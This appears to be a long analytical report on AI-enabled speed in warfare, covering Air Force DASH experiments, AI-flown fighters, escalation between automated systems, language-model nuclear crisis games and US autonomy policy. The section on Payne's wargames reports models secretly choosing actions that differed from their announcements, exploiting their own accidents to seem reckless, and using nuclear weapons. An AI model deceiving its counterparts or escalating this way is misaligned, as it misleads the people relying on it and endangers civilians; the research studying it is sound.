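A head start of a single shot is a large advantage when weapons are accurate and almost no advantage when they are inaccurate, although a faster rate of fire still helps then. A side can also lose a lot of accuracy by rushing and still be more likely to win. If the slower side hits 80 per cent of the time, the side that fires first has the better odds as long as it hits more than 44 per cent of the time.

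The model's assumptions favor the side that decides faster. Each side knows where the other is, neither runs out of ammunition, and there are no other aircraft to shoot down by mistake.

Slow decisions can harm a side's campaign without causing it to lose. Beckett, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, found that the American process for planning strikes in advance lagged behind the fighting in Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State. The coalition and its local allies still took back all of the group's territory because they were so much stronger.

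### What the Air Force measured in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tested planning software against its own crews since April 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers get a week or two to build a tool for one small part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons from a control room.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. Crews worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because they always used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but is unlikely to account for a sevenfold gain. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools from the first three experiments in a larger experiment called MASH.

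| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's, but some options unworkable |
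| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a plan with all its supporting forces | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in that time | No figures yet |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from the second row that the software was 400 times faster, which is the rate per option. A commander waiting for a set of options would get the set 120 times sooner.

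Some of the options in DASH 2 had subtle faults. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the series: a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Finding such faults takes expertise and time. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 of them. If the software ranks the solutions well, nobody has to read them all, but someone still has to check the ranking.

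The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best tool was both faster and better than the crews. Henley gives the figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains some of the reasons for the gap. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand.

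A real war would also be stressful and unfamiliar, so the software could well keep its advantage. But there might not be time for the same preparation, since an opponent won't wait for a company to tidy the data. The experiment also compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, and organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

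The MASH figure comes from one captain, whom Henley quotes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, told DefenseScoop that the initial trends mirrored earlier successes but the analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Another DASH, in July 2026, gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley reports no speeds for it in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, and quotes Ohlund as saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time".

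The published results cover how fast the crews and the software planned and how good the plans were, but not who won the simulated battle. A tournament that the US military announced in October 2026 may come closer to showing which side wins. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that Marines and other service members will fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

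### Dogfights without a published winner

Boyd's loop started with fighter combat, where a program has since beaten a human pilot in a simulator. At DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, programs first fought one another. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five rounds against an experienced F-16 pilot.

The program reacted faster and aimed more precisely than the pilot, but it had other advantages too. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position at every moment. The program also had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, so it could take head-on shots that a pilot in training has to avoid (The Washington Times, 2024). The contest therefore can't show how much of the 5–0 result came from speed.

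DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 an AI agent flew it against a crewed F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other, and the two pilots on board the X-62A never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). When reporters asked who had won, DARPA's programme manager declined to say. He told them the purpose was to show that the agents could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024).

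The flights have since become more ambitious. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. The X-62A has carried out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). It found its target, a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*), with an infrared sensor, which gives off no signal for an opponent to detect.

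AI-controlled jets now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Four Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, are undergoing their largest tests so far (Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*).

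AI can fly a fighter aggressively and safely, and it has won dogfights in a simulator. It probably wins close dogfights in real aircraft too, but no public result confirms this. Quick reactions should matter less at longer distances, because a pilot who detects and identifies the other aircraft first can often fire before the opponent is aware of the threat.

### Can a machine do the orienting?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes the most thorough case against equating speed with advantage. The case rests on orientation, the step in the loop that Boyd thought most important. Johnson argues that war is full of novelty, deception and disproportionate effects, so patterns from old data are a poor guide to it. Automation helps when information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable, but neither is likely in a crisis. Johnson concludes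 that AI cannot reliably support commanders' understanding of the strategic situation, let alone replace it.

Johnson's argument is theoretical and predates the wide use of large language models, and "cannot" now looks too strong. In DASH 3, software handled problems that were new to everyone better than trained crews did. But people had already done much of the orienting by deciding which facts mattered, writing the briefing and stating the commander's intent. The result shows that software can plan very well once people have interpreted the situation for it. It is weak evidence about what happens when that interpretation is wrong, as it was when the crew of the Vincennes took an airliner for an F-14.

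Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, thinks the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) suits two pilots in a dogfight but may not scale to a headquarters, where many people work through their own loops at different speeds. Daniels also distinguishes speed from timing. A force can get so far ahead of its opponent that its actions no longer relate to what the opponent is doing, and it may gain more by waiting until the opponent is weakest.

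A German research project offers some indirect support for the point about scale. In its simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, the results depended less on the number or quality of the vessels than on how well their capabilities worked together (Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers*, 2026). The project did not test speed itself.

White (2026), of the US Army War College, worries that armed forces are replacing the loop with a straight line from prediction to action. The system acts once a prediction passes a set level of confidence, and people decide only where to set that level. White counts Phalanx, Aegis and Ukraine's self-guiding drones as systems of this kind.

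Critics of speed often accuse its supporters of misreading Boyd, though neither of these essays makes that accusation. White takes Boyd's logic to mean going round the loop faster than the opponent, and readers who commented on the essay objected that this ignores the central role of orientation. They have a good case from the texts, but it doesn't settle who would win a battle, because Boyd never tested the loop. Johnson, who defends the loop, treats it as a helpful analogy and not as a proven theory of war.

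### How to bait a fast opponent

White's essay describes one way that speed can backfire. If a system always responds to a certain signal, an opponent who learns the signal can produce it on purpose. The system then responds before anyone has time to wonder why the signal appeared. It may waste an interceptor, turn towards the wrong part of the sky, or switch on a radar that gives away its position.

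Suppose a ship has 40 interceptors that never miss and fires one at every contact that looks like a missile. The opponent sends 30 cheap decoys, followed by 20 real missiles. An automatic defence uses 30 interceptors on the decoys, has ten left, and lets ten missiles through. If a ten-second check recognises 20 of the decoys, the ship wastes only ten interceptors and still has 30 for the 20 missiles. The slower defence is better here even if the delay lets a few missiles through. If the missiles leave no time for the check, the ship has to fire at everything, and whether it has enough interceptors depends on how many decoys the opponent can afford.

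People fall for decoys too, but different crews may react differently, and some will grow suspicious after a few odd contacts. If 50 ships run identical software, the same trick will work on all of them until somebody changes the software. Against a deceptive opponent, the speed that matters may therefore be how quickly a force can correct its software. The X-62A's developers made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies.

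White suggests requiring near-certainty before a system acts in an unclear crisis, accepting less certainty in a fast defensive battle, and setting up teams that try to fool their own side's systems. Requiring near-certainty gives limited protection against decoys. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* warns that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and a good decoy causes this kind of error. Testing with one's own decoys looks more promising, because it shows which tricks work. White gives no case of an enemy baiting an automatic system this way, so how often it would succeed is a matter of judgement.

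### Why a faster step may not make a faster cycle

Speed can also disappoint without any help from the enemy. If one step takes up a share *f* of the total time and software makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

In DASH 2, the software produced its set of options 120 times faster than the crews did. If an officer then needs five minutes to check the options, whether the crews or the software produced them, the total falls from 21 minutes to just over five, which is only about four times faster. Further improvements to the software would make almost no difference, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

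Breaking Defense reports that the planning task in DASH 3 is one of 13 steps the Air Force identifies in producing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing that one instantly would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

The cycle that produces American air strikes, for example, normally takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first mission. CSET's study breaks this cycle into stages.

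| Stage | Hours before the first mission | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Choose and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for everyone |
| Choose weapons and allocate aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather the data and draft the schedule |
| Write and send the orders | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents |
| Remaining time before the first mission | 12 to 0 | Outside the study |

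The third stage takes longest because each choice depends on others. Planners match a target with a weapon, the weapon with an aircraft, and the aircraft with a crew, escorts, radio frequencies and a tanker to refuel it. A cycle routinely includes hundreds of targets, so one change can disrupt many other missions.

Allocating aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours. CSET expects software to cut this to a few hours, including human review, and to reduce the writing of orders to the time people need to approve them. If allocation falls from 15 hours to three and the orders from six hours to one, the cycle shrinks from 72 hours to 55, about a quarter. The three middle stages occupy 48 hours of the cycle (CSET counts 60, but two of them overlap by 12), so 24 hours would remain even if software did all three instantly. These are forecasts, since nobody has yet run the cycle this way.

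The study also offers less support than the DASH results for letting software choose weapons. It describes software as unlikely to do this reliably and leaves the choice to experienced people. Mistakes like the infrared weapon in cloudy weather support this assessment, although AI has been improving quickly.

A shorter cycle may matter less than a more flexible one. One of the study's authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had become urgent. The planners already knew about the targets, but they lock the list 36 hours before the first mission and can't work through the effects of a late change by hand. Some aircraft stay on alert for urgent targets, but there are too few to hit dozens at once. Software that rearranged the schedule in minutes could have helped Franks even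 if the cycle still took 72 hours.

Software needs data before it can do this. Individual units hold much of that data in slides and spreadsheets they design themselves, and CSET considers access to it a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Staff also work from separate copies of the target list. If someone moves a building to the no-strike list and a planner has yesterday's copy, aircraft may still bomb it.

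Once planning speeds up, another step becomes the slowest. The Army already uses Maven to direct its artillery faster, and CSET asks whether the ammunition supply can keep up. Units report their stocks in messages that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners arrange deliveries by phone, email and chat. A battery that receives 400 shells a day and fires them twice as fast will run out in half the time. It benefits if hitting targets sooner matters, but it doesn't hit more targets.

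### When a speed advantage is decisive

Deciding faster is most likely to win a fight when one successful action can end it and the human decision is the slowest remaining step. The faster side also needs information that its opponent can't easily fake, and enough weapons to use the time it gains. These conditions usually hold for a ship under attack by a few fast missiles, a pilot in a dogfight close enough to see the other aircraft, and a network defender who has to cut off an intruder within seconds.

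A large attack with decoys meets only some of these conditions. The defender has to act fast without wasting interceptors, so the best defence may be to automate fire against contacts that are expensive to imitate and let people check the rest. An air campaign of several weeks meets hardly any of the conditions, though mobile launchers are the main exception. No single strike ends the campaign, approval takes up little of the 72 hours, and supplies limit how much a faster staff can do.

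Even where speed is decisive, the advantage may not last. The first shot was worth so much in the duel because only one side had it. Once the opponent buys similar software, that lead disappears, and both sides still have less time for checking than they used to.

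## What happens when both sides automate?

When only one side has automated, people on the other side can still notice that something odd is happening. Once both have, their machines react to each other and can go through many rounds before anyone looks, which can end badly even if neither machine malfunctions.

Two booksellers on Amazon showed by accident in 2011 what can happen when both sides automate. One seller's software set the price of a biology textbook at 0.9983 times the rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense for the seller using it, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, and the more expensive copy passed $23 million before a person stepped in.

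Suppose two fleets of patrol drones face each other across a disputed strait. Each has orders only to match the number of drones the other side sends, but each fleet's sensors count 10 per cent too many. If one side sends 10 drones, the other replies with 11, the first then sends about 12, and after 25 replies one side is sending 108. If one fleet sends *a* times the number it faces and the other sends *b* times, each full exchange of one reply per side multiplies the numbers by *a* × *b*, so they grow whenever that product is above 1.

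If officers approve one reply a day, the growth takes 25 days, and somebody will probably ask what is going on. At one reply every ten seconds, it takes just over four minutes. The rule is equally aggressive at both speeds, but at the higher speed more rounds happen before a person can look. Either side could stop the spiral alone. If one fleet sends 15 per cent fewer drones than it really faces, the product falls to 0.85 × 1.1, or about 0.94, and the numbers shrink, though that fleet has to accept being outnumbered for a while.

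### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Stock exchanges record every trade, so they offer better evidence than any battlefield. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the event from those records. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

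| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 p.m. | A mutual-fund group's software starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The price is down 5.1%, buyers' offers are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange halts trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. | More than 20,000 trades in other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
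| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

The fund's software was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading by anyone therefore made it sell faster, even though tying sales to market volume looks cautious. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level.

Many of the other traders were high-frequency firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, these firms didn't cause the crash, but they made it worse by taking the last good offers ahead of slower traders. In the later journal version, the researchers find that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These firms and the other short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

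The halt was automatic too. When the exchange's software detected that waiting orders were about to push the price outside a fixed range, it stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to work out what is wrong, but the pause stopped each sale from setting off the next. One episode can't prove that the halt caused the recovery, although the timing is suggestive. The halt covered only one market, and hundreds of shares and funds kept falling elsewhere.

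### Why nobody can halt a war this way

The exchange could stop everyone at once because every E-mini trade passed through its computers, and the traders had accepted its rules in advance. The halt was fair, since no one could gain by trading through it. Afterwards, exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd share trades.

No institution can quickly and reliably stop fighting between two armed forces. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it usually needs days, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. A country that pauses alone may lose ships to an opponent that doesn't, and a missile strike can't be undone afterward.

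A country can build limits into its own automated systems. For example, a commander might let a ship's defences return fire automatically three times and then require a new order. The exchange may then end if the first shot was a mistake. But if it was the start of a real attack, the crew loses time when it most needs it, so the limit makes more sense for patrol drones than for a ship's last defence against missiles. The opponent also can't see the setting, so it won't know that a pause is coming.

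### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) uses a wargame to explore how such exchanges might unfold. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous forces.

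The players could choose how much their systems did without human approval, and they used the settings to signal resolve. But switching a fleet to automatic also removes the person who might have held fire an hour later, which makes the next incident harder to contain.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which Wong says happened "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but Wong recalls that the game changed once the fighting killed people.

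RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down, and that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Sinking a crewed ship kills sailors, so an opponent must expect a response that sinking an uncrewed boat might not bring.

This was one exploratory game, so it doesn't show how likely such escalation is. No real autonomous weapons took part, and the machines' behaviour depended on what the designers and players assumed about them. The designers had also set out to learn whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate at machine speed, and other players might have avoided that outcome. Still, the game showed one way it could happen, and planners can look for the same weakness in their own systems.

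### Language models in nuclear crises

A wargame with human players takes days and is hard to repeat, so since 2024 researchers have run many crisis games with language models as the players. The first widely cited study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models as the leaders of invented nations. According to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was the only one that had not been trained with human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful moves were still more common than violent ones. The models tested are now long out of date.

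*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move had been replaced.

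At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. After a nuclear move, the opponent stepped back only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

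GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns left, so a losing side could no longer hope to recover later. It did not limit the time the model had to think, so the result is not evidence about the effect of speed. Payne also cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose other details may have mattered.

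The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and ran every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

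The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency makes it harder to justify using a model as an adviser. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though part of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

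Even the language used can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless rival, running each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. Where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. The game made a launch the surest way to win and ruled out retaliation, so these rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, but changing the language should not have such a large effect when the strategic problem stays the same.

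In long simulations, models may also gradually shift toward strikes that would harm more civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and scored the civilian casualties implied by the strikes the models chose. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

### How much do these games say about real crises?

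Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games and Jensen's 2 per cent is a share of answers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would contain at least one. A small risk per decision can therefore add up to a large risk over a crisis, and faster systems fit more decisions into a crisis.

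The set-up probably explains much of the remaining gap. Payne's models had an opponent, a reputation and something to win, and the accident rule could only make moves more escalatory, just as the drone sensors always counted too many. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of a crisis as long as they set their own aims. When the researchers explicitly told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and their models also wrote moves freely instead of picking from a menu, so the test can't show which feature produced the restraint.

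If the explicit goal was the main cause of the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because armed forces give their staffs explicit goals all the time. An adviser told to win a dispute would be in the same situation.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games teach us about language models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that the training texts shape how the models play. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The doubts that officials voice in private rarely appear in the training texts.

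Few studies compare models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national-security experts and to players simulated by models, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent across their scenarios. Companies have also replaced most of the tested models with newer ones. The studies give good reason to test a model repeatedly before a headquarters relies on its advice, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of a real war.

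### Six minutes to decide about a nuclear attack

Nuclear warning is the hardest case for human control because the time is short and the stakes are extremely high. A missile from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. In that time, satellites have to spot the launch, officers have to judge the report and reach the president, and silo crews need several minutes to carry out an order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide.

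The deadline comes from launch on warning, a policy of firing one's own missiles before the attacker's arrive, on the evidence of sensors alone. The policy is meant to save missiles in silos that the attack might destroy. A country prepared to absorb the first explosions and retaliate later does not face the same deadline.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors what the signals meant. Tension was already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

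Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate in full. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not trust it. The operators watching the satellite pictures could see no missile, and ground radars did not confirm one. Even so, he said he had been far from certain. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

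Petrov had evidence from outside the machine and a reason to expect mistakes, which reviewers in the experiments on automation bias often lacked. His argument about the five missiles came from knowing how a war would begin, which Boyd would have called orientation. Designers could build a rule like that into software, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

Other people would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, so Petrov can't be said to have prevented a nuclear war alone. His reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles could also have been wrong, because an attacker might fire a few first to kill the leadership. Another officer on duty that night might well have reported the alarm as genuine.

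### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union also automated part of its nuclear command. A system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. By the usual account it works like this:

1. Leaders switch it on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
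4. If it detects explosions and the leadership is silent, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to fire, special rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes Perimeter simply as an automated system for launching nuclear weapons. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it and later spoke publicly about it, said that people in the bunker kept the final decision. By his account, software does most of the monitoring, and the launch decision is delegated in advance to the people in the bunker.

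Yarynich also thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader facing an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that the country would strike back even if the leadership died. Automating retaliation can therefore give people more time to judge whether a warning is real.

The third step is dangerous because armies routinely attack an opponent's communications at the start of a war. CSIS warns that doing this to a nuclear-armed rival could trigger a dead-hand response. Perimeter must also detect explosions, which makes it safer than a system that reacts to lost communications alone. But a limited nuclear strike combined with broken radio links might produce the same signals as the destruction of the government.

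Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes the defence analyst Adam Lowther, who argued that the United States may need a similar automated strategic response based on AI. Only a minority supports the idea, according to the same source.

### Why people stay despite the deadline

The threshold for automatic action in network defence, C ÷ (C + D), also explains much of the reluctance to automate missile launches. Here C is the harm of launching on a false alarm, and D is the harm of waiting when the attack is real. If launching by mistake is ten times as bad as losing some missiles in their silos, an automatic launch is justified only when the chance that the attack is real exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

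Real attacks are so rare that an alarm alone almost never reaches that level. If a serious false alarm happens once in ten years and a real attack once in a thousand, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. These rates are illustrative, since no country has ever launched such an attack. An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, but even if half of all alarms were real then, the chance that any one was real would be well short of 91 per cent. The rarity of attacks also makes the software hard to test. Engineers can test a Phalanx gun against real targets, but they can test a nuclear warning system only with simulated attacks.

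Forces that survive a first strike reduce D. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate hours or days later, and neither a computer nor a leader has to decide within minutes. Britain relies entirely on these submarines for nuclear deterrence. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letter stays in a safe on board.

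A country with few missiles and no secure submarines may lose any ability to retaliate if it waits, so it has the strongest reason to launch early or automate. A state can therefore benefit from helping an opponent feel confident that it could retaliate.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

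The United States and China committed to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The commitment includes no inspections and doesn't cover the software that produces attack warnings. It would still allow a president to decide in six minutes on the basis of a computer's recommendation.

Two years later the subject widened to military decisions in general. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China said more loosely that the two countries should keep AI under human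 control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's wording is vague. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the treasury secretary as ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". Two patrol drones exchanging fire over a strait might not count as major, but they could still start an escalation. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each shot to choosing a mode at the start of the day. The promise still has some value, because officials on both sides can now ask for details without first arguing that the subject matters.

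### Buying time with a telephone

With no outside authority to impose pauses, the two sides have to arrange their own. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of the Soviet leader's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year.

The United States and China have been adding links of this kind. In November 2025 they agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate any problems", according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). Axios reported that Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a September 2026 summit.

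A communication channel is only useful if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Messages can also fail to reach the people who need them. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews, and their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

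A phone call is also too slow for machines that reply every ten seconds. By the time two officers are talking, the drones over the strait may have finished their 25 rounds. The call becomes useful once a limit in the software has stopped the exchange and each side is deciding whether to resume it. Even then, an officer who says the first shot was an accident has to convince the other side. In Payne's games, the models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, for example by letting the opponent think they were reckless, and a government that had attacked on purpose would have a strong reason to call it a malfunction. Sharing the system's records could help, but either side might refuse because the records would show an opponent how its weapons work.

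## Who sets the degree of human involvement, and by what rules?

Patrol drones will stop after three automatic exchanges only if someone with authority has ordered that limit. Governments set general policy, senior officials approve weapons, headquarters issue rules of engagement, and the officer on the scene chooses the operating mode. Each level can restrict what the level below may allow.

The United States has published its general policy in unusual detail in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

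### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Clause 1.2.a requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon before anyone switches it on, so it does not require manual control.

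The directive therefore has no general rule that a human must be in the loop, and the phrase doesn't appear in it. It also contains a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. This contradicts a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

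Its definitions depend on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone sent to destroy the six tanks on a certain hill is semi-autonomous, even if it finds its own way and times its own attack. A drone sent to destroy any T-72 within ten kilometres is an autonomous weapon.

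That label also covers supervised weapons, although the Congressional Research Service uses it more narrowly and excludes them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update to settle what the term means.

Much of the decision cycle falls outside the directive because clause 1.1.b excludes cyber tools, mines, and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. The exclusion seems to cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them.

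For the weapons it covers, the directive relies mostly on testing and approval. Engineers must test a weapon against an opponent who adapts. Under clause 1.2.a(1)(b), the weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must stop.

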